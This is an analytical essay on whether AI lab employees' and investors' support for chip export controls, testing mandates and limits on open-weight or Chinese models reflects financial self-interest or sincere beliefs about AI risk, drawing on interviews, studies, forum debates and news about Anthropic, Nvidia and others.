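In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer suggested a version of the argument that holds despite the exemption. A large company may want to write its existing practices into law, so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. This could work against other large labs as well as start-ups. The benefit is probably small for transparency rules, since few customers would change supplier because a lab had to publish a safety plan. It could be much larger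 if the law required expensive tests that one lab already ran and another did not.

Even then, a rule could be worth having. Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### No rules for anyone

A shareholder who cares only about money may prefer no regulation at all, because any rule costs something and the business that rivals lose may never reach the shareholder's own firm. If so, chip controls and SB 53 are the wrong places to look for bias, which would appear instead as opposition to rules or silence about them.

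*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this view, although its case against a central AI regulator would be stronger if big companies were asking for protection. It finds the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades" and argues that large firms have more often exploited existing regulations than sought new ones. The reluctance of other major labs to support SB 53 fits that pattern, as does Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws and is funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

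*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of AI companies and governments weakening regulation, most often by trying to shape public debate and knowledge, or to evade or reinterpret existing law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that companies and officials most often argued that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". Both are arguments for fewer rules across the industry. However, the count gives a passing remark the same weight as a costly campaign, so it cannot show where most of the money or influence went.

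Anthropic supported a law that applied to itself, and it funded Public First Action, which backs AI safeguards. This is evidence against the view that lab money is used to resist regulation. Someone who holds that view can answer that Anthropic is one company among several, or that it supports mild rules to avoid harsher ones. The second answer is hard to test because it treats even support for regulation as a sign of opposition.

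All three views could be right about different people. Founders with nearly all their wealth in one lab gain most from rules on competitors, while investors spread across the industry gain most from no rules. Evidence that OpenAI's president funds opposition to state laws does not show what an Anthropic engineer wants.

### How donors could converge without planning to

Donors can favour their own firm without meaning to. In March 2026, after Transformer's article about the money that Anthropic's staff were about to give away, a writer within the effective altruism movement set out how this might happen:

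1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes, which led some of them to work at AI companies.
2. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, Anthropic above all, and their employees became rich.
3. The employees now give through advisers and grantmakers that the movement built. The recipients include groups that evaluate and oversee AI companies.
4. Employees at the same company hear the same information, mix with the same people, consult the same advisers and own the same shares. Their ideas about which safety work is useful become more alike.
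5. Their donations favour groups whose work is compatible with the company's continued operation, such as those running tests that feed into its own safety policy. Groups that want it to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority receive little.
6. Groups that come to depend on this money become less able to publish findings that threaten the donors' company.

On this account, self-interest can shape what people support without anyone lying or giving an instruction. An employee who gradually adopts the company's view of AI safety will probably feel that she is learning more about the subject, and she may be. Mistakes are also harder to notice in AI safety than in global health, where a charity can count malaria nets and estimate the lives saved. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes a think tank prevented, so donors have to rely on expert judgement, and many of the experts work at AI companies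 or at groups that donors from those companies fund.

The writer thought the weakest step in the argument was inferring capture from many separate preferences. Perhaps people are just funding what they believe in. Anthropic's thousands of employees do not all agree, and employees of drug companies give to critics of the drug industry. The writer replied that the argument requires only enough agreement to shift the overall pattern of funding.

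Donors' separate preferences threaten a group's independence much more when a few advisers or grantmakers allocate the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a budget of $10 million and gets $6 million of it from 600 Anthropic employees, who give $10,000 each. If they choose for themselves and a third of them stop giving because they dislike one of the group's reports, it loses $2 million, which would hurt but which it could survive. If all 600 follow the same adviser, a single change of recommendation could cost the group $6 million. The advice that Anthropic's donors receive therefore matters more than the number of donors.

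The financial part of the argument is weaker. An employee with a typical stake gains too little from any one rule to make political spending worthwhile, although she might still favour her company when choosing between charities. Her colleagues, reading and advisers would influence her even if she owned no shares. A commenter added that Anthropic tends to hire people who already share its approach, and the writer agreed that this was important. If so, some employees would have funded the same groups before they joined. Similar giving among Anthropic staff could therefore result from financial bias, workplace influence or prior belief.

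Wei and colleagues define "capture" as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The forum writer used a much less demanding definition, which counts a group as captured once its funding weakens its capacity to criticise the funder, even if it never has reason to do so. That standard is sensible for deciding who should pay an auditor, but a claim that a group has already been captured in this sense is nearly impossible to refute, because even a fiercely critical report would not prove that the group was free to write a harsher one.

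Some evidence supports the kind of selection the writer described. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. People who give policy advice can also have undisclosed interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent 2024 proposal for AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had for-profit industry affiliations that they did not disclose there. Readers would want to know about those affiliations, but they do not alone show that the proposal would have been different without them.

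The forum writer also gave reasons the problem might never become serious. Governments in Britain, the United States and the EU were putting more money into AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, had begun to fund it. In the example above, another $20 million from such sources would reduce the share of the group's budget that depends on Anthropic staff from 60% to 20%. Grantmakers might also have conflict-of-interest rules that protect the groups they fund, though the writer did not know which rules existed. METR's refusal of money from AI companies and their executives is another safeguard, but it does not cover outside investors and cannot remove the social ties that Sacks complained about. The writer included numerical predictions so that others could check the argument later.

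### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before Anthropic's staff had much money to give away and before SB 53 existed. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in Europe. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

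The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI. Wei and colleagues reported these counts, among others:

| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
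| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to share or withhold | 9 |
| Status: using prestige or technical reputation to win deference | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing journalists or news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction: delaying or disrupting rule-making | 1 |
| Information overload: giving officials more than they can assess | 1 |

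Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. When they described what capture might look like, most worried about weak rules or none, which supports the view that lab money is used to oppose regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The other said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This objection is still reasonable, because a company that can spend a billion dollars on training can usually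 afford an audit too, but it is weaker for a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model without paying for such a run.

Interviews like these are useful because much lobbying leaves no public record. Someone who has worked in Congress can describe private meetings, or companies that praise regulation in public but support it much less in private. The counts are much less useful. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not show that it is the most effective channel, the sample was not random, and the list that interviewees saw may have prompted some answers. Interviewees could also only infer companies' motives, and their inferences differed. One thought some firms sincerely put public safety first, while another said even sincere positions can be "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by people with more selfish aims.

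Also, the study examined companies and trade associations, not how employees or investors spend their own money, and the list had no separate entry for private gifts to advocacy groups. Several interviewees thought industry could influence think tanks in the same way it could influence universities, which comes closest to the forum writer's concern. But an employee who donates to a think tank may not want what the company wants when it funds one.

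*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, which allows a partial check on one of the channels, information overload. If businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. They contained less evidence overall for their length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which information overload was mentioned only once. The comments can't test the more common complaint, that companies withhold information, because they show only what companies submitted.

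## The case that beliefs about danger explain the same preferences

Dario Amodei warned about badly specified AI goals in 2017, more than three years before he left OpenAI to start Anthropic. If people at the labs reached their policy views before they owned any shares, the shares can't have produced those views. This is the simplest answer to the charge of self-interest, though it is more convincing for some policies than for others.

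### Two fears and the rules that follow

In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for the policies he supports. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose deep repression at home. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers never intended.

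Chip controls follow from the first fear if Amodei is right about how AI improves. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that a system's power roughly equals the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms' efficiency was about doubling each year. Together, these would multiply power by between 6 and 20 each year. At those rates, a country with a tenth as many chips but otherwise equal developers would be nine to sixteen months behind. Export controls can keep China short of chips because, in Amodei's view, it can make only limited numbers itself.

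Distillation partly makes up for that shortage, since it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, so he wants a crackdown on distillation too. But his first fear gives him no reason to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because the model he worries about most might be trained in secret and handed only to China's army and security ministry. He acknowledged that banning their use would protect American labs from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

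The second fear is a reason to test models before release. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whichever country it comes from, and nobody can recall its weights after release. In 2023 Amodei asked Congress to consider making new models pass safety tests before release. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also asked that the government be able to block models that fail, as aviation regulators can with unsafe aircraft.

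He has argued for the two policies together since at least 2023, when he told the senators that controls on the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". On this reasoning, someone who wants to slow American labs has good reason to slow Chinese ones first, so support for chip controls is not necessarily an attempt to escape regulation at home. A lab could still use this argument as an excuse, because it can always say that America's lead is not yet big enough.

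### The extra belief that chip controls need

Fear of AI alone does not lead people to support chip controls. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to Amodei's warnings, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation can work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey also worried about arms races between governments or companies. Someone with that worry could easily conclude that export controls will make China race harder.

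Believing that AI is dangerous is a reason to support chip controls only if one also believes that an American lead is safer than an agreement with Beijing, or at least must come first. Amodei believes something close to this, although he thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-made biological weapons may be possible.

The extra belief is convenient for an American lab because it is a reason to restrict Chinese competitors and to avoid stopping alone. In the 2023 testimony, Amodei also gave it as one of his three reasons for building AI at all, since giving up the technology "would simply hand over its power" to adversaries. The belief may still be true. But if owning shares has shaped any of his views, it is more likely to have shaped this one than his worry about misaligned models, which he had when he owned no part of Anthropic.

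### What Amodei believed before Anthropic

*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises the worries Amodei had in July 2017, when he was a research scientist at OpenAI. He thought an intelligent system has to predict what will happen, act on its predictions and pursue complex goals, and that researchers had concentrated on the first two. If those got far enough ahead of the third, people might build human-level AI with too little experience of telling it what they wanted. Amodei's group was working on this by showing people pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour, asking which was better, and training the system on their answers. He thought the risk would be much higher if human-level AI arrived quickly, through larger versions of existing methods.

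That month he also said in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that he wanted to stay at OpenAI and work on safety until human-level AI arrived. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so he had no shares in it to protect. In the same interview he named Chris Olah, then at Google, as someone who thought about safety. Tom Brown co-authored the paper on human comparisons. Olah and Brown later founded Anthropic with him, after a group left OpenAI. He dates that departure to the end of 2020 in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

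These sources are good evidence that the fear of misalignment came first, but much weaker evidence that the fear of China did. By July 2023 Amodei was presenting both fears and both remedies to the Senate, and Fox News reported his advice on the supply chain as a call to limit exports. Anthropic had just launched Claude 2 in the United States and was worth a tiny fraction of its present $1.5 trillion. But Amodei was already a founder, and founders expect their companies to grow, so he already had a financial incentive when he testified.

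Amodei told the senators that strict tests could slow AI development considerably, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". His testimony did not commit him to anything, but this statement is hard to explain as salesmanship, because a chief executive who cared only about growth would have had little reason to volunteer it.

Stable beliefs about danger do not explain all of Amodei's positions on regulation. He wanted mandatory tests in 2023, had mixed feelings about a California safety bill in 2024, and supported laws in 2025 that required little more than transparency. In 2026 he called for mandatory tests again. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He also says that transparency, chip controls and data on jobs felt like all that was politically possible.

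That is reasonable, but he had asked for pass-or-fail tests in 2023 while admitting that the science of testing was at an early stage. A sceptic could say that Anthropic asked for less once it had more revenue to lose, but that doesn't explain why it asked for more in 2026, when it had more to lose than ever. The sceptic then has to argue that Anthropic expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

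### Worried people took the jobs

If a lab mostly attracts people who already worry about AI, that selection could explain both their shares and their politics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about AI. Half of them and a tenth of the other 800 join a particular lab, so the lab hires 100 worried people and 80 others. Suppose also that 80% of worried people support chip controls and 30% of the others do, wherever they work and whatever they own. Support is then 58% inside the lab and 36% outside it. A survey would find a 22-point gap between shareholders and everyone else, even though owning shares had no effect on support.

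Joe Carlsmith, for example, made his views public before he had any lab equity. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and wrote at length about how advanced AI might seize power from humans. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and counted Anthropic among the companies that could cause it. He also thought that a wiser world would forbid every company, including his new employer, from trying to build superintelligence, and that he would probably push harder than Anthropic for some kinds of regulation, views that nobody could infer from his pay.

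Selection also affects which worried people work at labs. Carlsmith discussed the argument that people who want to restrain AI development should do it from outside the companies. He disagreed, but some people who accept it will have turned down jobs at labs or never applied. Lab employees are therefore a sample of worried people who think working at a lab is acceptable. They may be unusually supportive of chip controls and unusually unenthusiastic about a pause even before they receive any shares. If so, their donations will lean the way the self-interest hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason.

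### Agreement from people without a stake

If beliefs about danger are enough to explain these preferences, some people who own no part of a lab should share them. The clearest case is the US government, which first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The officials who wrote those rules were concerned with China's military, and Anthropic was then a small research company.

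Others have shared the fear, though not necessarily the remedy. Cain (2023), who worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned senators in *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* that China had used AI to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance state, and that American business leaders had helped. In March 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, raised concerns similar to Amodei's about AI and biological weapons. Matheny also commented on a draft of Amodei's 2026 essay, so the two did not reach their conclusions entirely independently.

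Testing had similar support. Professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified alongside Amodei in July 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). Every speaker endorsed testing and auditing, according to Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II*.

Donors are harder to compare. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn funded AI safety work before most Anthropic employees had money to donate, but both also invested in Anthropic. A think-tank researcher who owns no shares may still be working on a grant from either man.

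Agreement of this kind shows that a person can support chip controls without a financial reason, but not that any particular shareholder's support is free of one. Officials may want the controls because of China's army, while a founder may want them partly because of competition from China's AI companies.

### What shareholders say about their own bias

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since he could lose a lot of money if his work led him to conclude, correctly, that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he still planned to accept the shares for now, partly to have money to donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as security, career freedom and perhaps having children. He said he would give them up if he later decided the conflict was too serious. He added that a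 cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

Another Anthropic employee with equity joined the discussion and said that it barely affected their decisions. They gave several reasons:

- They had found it easy to pledge half their shares to charity, in a legally binding form.
- They did not remember ever thinking about the share price while arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money.
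- If money had much influence over them, they would have put far more effort into reducing their taxes.
- Friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job seemed to them much stronger sources of bias. Even living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had ten times the effect.

The employee also argued that colleagues together own far more Anthropic stock than any one person does, and that many of them will give to the same causes. Someone who cares about those causes therefore already wants Anthropic to do well. The employee estimated that giving up their own shares would remove only about 1% of that charitable incentive. This is a good reason not to make a fuss about one person's shares, but it implies that the wider problem is worse, because people who own nothing can also be biased if they expect Anthropic's money to fund the work they care about.

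Someone replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that there isn't one. People see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

The objection is strong against the employee's claim never to think of the share price, since a biased and an unbiased employee could both say that honestly. It is weaker against what the employee did. A binding pledge is evidence that private wealth was not the main concern, although pledged shares still give their owner a reason to want the company to succeed. If the employee is right about friends and colleagues, the bias remains, but working at a lab would shape people's politics more than owning part of it would. Neither the share-price account nor the prior-belief account would then be quite right.

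The reader who had questioned Carlsmith had earlier proposed a partial remedy, in *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*. Nearly everyone at the AI companies receives much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The proposal was to pay those people entirely in cash. Commenters raised three objections:

1. A warning is more believable from someone who loses money by giving it.
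2. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else remain part of the group, so colleagues may be more willing to accept a costly decision from them.
3. Replacing equity with cash is expensive. One commenter put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it equity, so a thousand of them would need roughly $600 million more in cash each year.

The third objection mostly disappears if the change covers only evaluators, who are a small fraction of staff. The first two are stronger, but they depend on the evaluator giving the warning. The commenter who raised them still favoured cash.

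The same issue arises when governments ask lab employees for advice. *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation*, a discussion between habryka and TurnTrout, a safety researcher at Google's AI lab, argued that such researchers may have to testify about rules that would hurt Google's share price, and that they should feel able to recommend liability or even closing Google's programme to build human-level AI. TurnTrout was not very worried that owning shares would bias him, which he called "equity-induced drift", but he would accept a 2% loss to be financially neutral. On $1 million of shares, that is $20,000.

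Holden Karnofsky had a much larger conflict. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and when he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky agreed that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He said that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect, and that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He actually worked on milder measures, which were to identify dangerous capabilities early and get companies to commit to pausing if they lacked adequate protections. That work would still cost a lab money if it worked, so it is stronger evidence than his stated support for a pause.

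### Where the two explanations part

The table compares a shareholder who wants to protect the share price, mainly at competitors' expense, with one who shares both of Amodei's fears and his distrust of Beijing. A selfish shareholder who instead wanted no regulation would oppose most of the list, and one who wanted rules that small firms can't afford to follow would welcome testing.

Chip controls, the most common example in this debate, cannot distinguish self-interest from beliefs about danger because both predict support. The rows marked "Yes" can distinguish them, but only if the shareholder gives something up. For example, Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models after critics accused him of wanting one to protect his business, but a selfish executive might have done the same.

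| Measure | To protect the share price | To reduce the two dangers | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | For | For | No |
| Limits on open-weight models | For broad limits, including on harmless models that compete on price | For limits only on models that fail safety tests | **Yes**, on harmless models |
| Measures against Chinese developers | For all of them, including bans on use by American businesses | For action against distillation, with no reason to want bans on use | **Yes**, on bans |
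| Transparency duties | Mildly for, or indifferent | For | Hardly |
| Mandatory testing above a compute threshold | Against, unless the lab expects to pass more easily than its rivals | For, even when it delays the lab's own models | **Yes**, if the tests are costly for the lab |
| Liability for harms | Against | Mildly for, since damages come too late in a catastrophe | Slightly |
| A pause in development | Against, unless the lab leads and expects to be overtaken | Against pausing alone, but for a verified pause that includes China if the danger is high enough | **Yes**, on a verified global pause |

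## Chip controls, open-weight models and Chinese developers

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to restrict sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that export controls did not yet cover. Anthropic called the gap a loophole, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). By late April the administration required licences for those sales, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Dataconomy's *Nvidia fires back at Anthropic over AI chip export rules* (2025). Officials may well have acted without Anthropic's help. Still, Anthropic had asked for a rule that would hurt the maker of chips its models run on, and the two companies were soon arguing in public.

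### The diffusion rule and Nvidia's charge

They argued about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and was due to take effect in May. It put countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries could buy limited numbers of advanced chips, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. Part of the aim was to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries.

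Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Smugglers could exploit this by placing many orders just below the limit, so Anthropic wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement. Anthropic's own summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), also proposed loosening the rule to give middle-tier countries with secure data centres more chips if they signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.

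The submission argued that earlier controls were already slowing Chinese labs. It cited an Epoch AI estimate that, since late 2021, American labs had increased the computing power used for training fivefold each year and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the American advantage grows by two-thirds a year. It also quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who had called the chip embargo his main constraint and said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results.

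Given these figures, controls might protect national security, but they might equally be worth money to Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. Some of the submission is easier to explain by commercial interest than by security. It asked the government to ensure that new AI infrastructure is built "in America and by American firms". Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will take the lead in AI gives him little reason to care whether an American or a French company builds a data centre in France.

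Anthropic's support for the diffusion rule, however, suggests that suppressing open models was not its main aim. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the exemption would push middle-tier countries towards open models, with China presenting itself as their patron. Anthropic therefore backed a rule that regulated its own kind of product but not its open-weight competitors. It could have asked for the exemption to end, but none of its three recommendations would have done that. The rule's burden on Anthropic was probably light, since a lab can serve many foreign customers from American data centres.

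Nvidia responded by mocking Anthropic's claim that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Its spokesperson added that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. The sentence doesn't name Anthropic, but both TechRepublic and Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, treated it as an accusation against the company. Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company", and that smuggling and shell companies were well documented.

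Later events support Anthropic's general claim about smuggling, though not its claim about the lobsters. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. None of this shows whether Anthropic also had a commercial motive.

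Nvidia's interest was obvious, because export controls cost it sales. Anthropic's was less direct, but many chips were at stake. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, so tighter controls could still have kept them available to American labs.

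Huang also has an argument that does not depend on Nvidia's profits. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would take the business Nvidia had to give up, and he still argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. But Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Both men could be right, since controls might hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry later. That later effect would matter to a donor who fears Chinese military power in the 2030s, but not to a shareholder who plans to sell in 2027.

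### Where the companies stood afterwards

The Trump administration never enforced the diffusion rule. In December 2025, after Huang had lobbied for months, it agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported.

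In September 2026 Anthropic resigned from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, because ITI had asked Congress to remove three chip bills from the annual defence bill. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, describes what each would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review export licences for sensitive chips before they take effect.
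- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

OpenAI and Google are members of ITI. If chip controls simply protect American labs from Chinese competition, both companies should want them about as much as Anthropic does, yet they belonged to ITI while it was lobbying against these bills. Membership is weak evidence of what either company wants, because a trade association works on many issues and ITI claimed only a "broad consensus". They might also have been happy to let Anthropic lobby while they stayed on good terms with Nvidia, but that would explain silence better than support for a group on the other side. Google also rents out computing power, so it may have more to lose from export limits than a lab that only builds models.

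*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI companies invoke international competition to avoid regulation at home. It quotes March 2025 submissions to the government in which OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. This supports the view that labs mostly want fewer rules for themselves, but that view fits Anthropic poorly, since Anthropic supported rules at home as well as controls abroad.

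Export controls can also hurt the lab that supports them. In the summer of 2026 the White House identified a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Those controls applied to models, not chips, but they show that a lab cannot count on the government to use its export powers only against competitors. Anthropic still supported the three chip bills afterwards.

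The politics changed in November, after reports that US officials suspected an associate of Huang's of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang says he never believed she was an asset. In mid-November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting computing power, because many Chinese labs had been renting when they could not buy the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to go to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on closed models' weights, so it lifted a restriction on closed labs while adding one on their Chinese competitors.

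By the end of November even Nvidia was signalling that it might support limits on sales to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero, so a ban on those sales would have cost it little. Limits on rented computing power are a better test of whether Nvidia had changed its position, because in July it had said they could have "a material impact on our business".

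### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Until the summer of 2026, the cheapest Chinese models were clearly weaker than the best American ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, then came close to matching them at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. American companies could download Kimi K3 and run it themselves instead of paying for Claude or ChatGPT.

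OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that summer, before the industry organised to defend them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that closed labs stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI said it supported open models within a "national framework", but did not explain how this would work. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although there were not yet detailed safety standards for American models.

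On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. According to a summary by PPC Land, a trade publication, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American users who lacked a licence. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and Kimi's success had strengthened those who favoured restrictions.

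One of the report's anonymous sources said that leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If true, this is the most direct evidence that someone in the industry wanted a ban that would protect closed labs. But the source named no lab, and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

On 24 July the industry published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions. It argued that open models let small companies use AI without paying frontier prices, create competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledged that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but said that defenders need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Nvidia led the effort, and Microsoft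 and Meta signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, bringing the total to 77 organisations, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories had interests too. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, cloud companies can rent out the machines, and start-ups get a cheaper product. Meta publishes open models. OpenAI also has one, but it makes its money from closed models and had warned about open ones shortly before signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would support in private.

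David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and Anthropic's absence made it the obvious target. Amodei answered on 27 July in the statement that set out his two fears about AI. He rejected a ban, admitted that one would shield American companies from competition, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that they widen access and give customers more control.

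Amodei disagreed with the letter about security. It claimed that openness helps defenders, but Anthropic thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to build even if everything went well. He asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban.

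Anthropic could easily have looked less self-interested by signing the letter, as OpenAI and Google did. Its refusal is some evidence that Amodei meant what he said about security, because the company lost goodwill while it was preparing for a public offering. But a company that did not want to endorse its competitors' products would probably have refused too.

### Distillation

The dispute over distillation involves Anthropic's business more directly than the dispute over chips. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against Claude. OpenAI has also warned about distillation, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, described Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. By April 2026 the subject had reached the Senate, where Toner (2026), a former OpenAI director who leads a Georgetown University research centre, testified about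 "so-called 'distillation attacks'" at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation.

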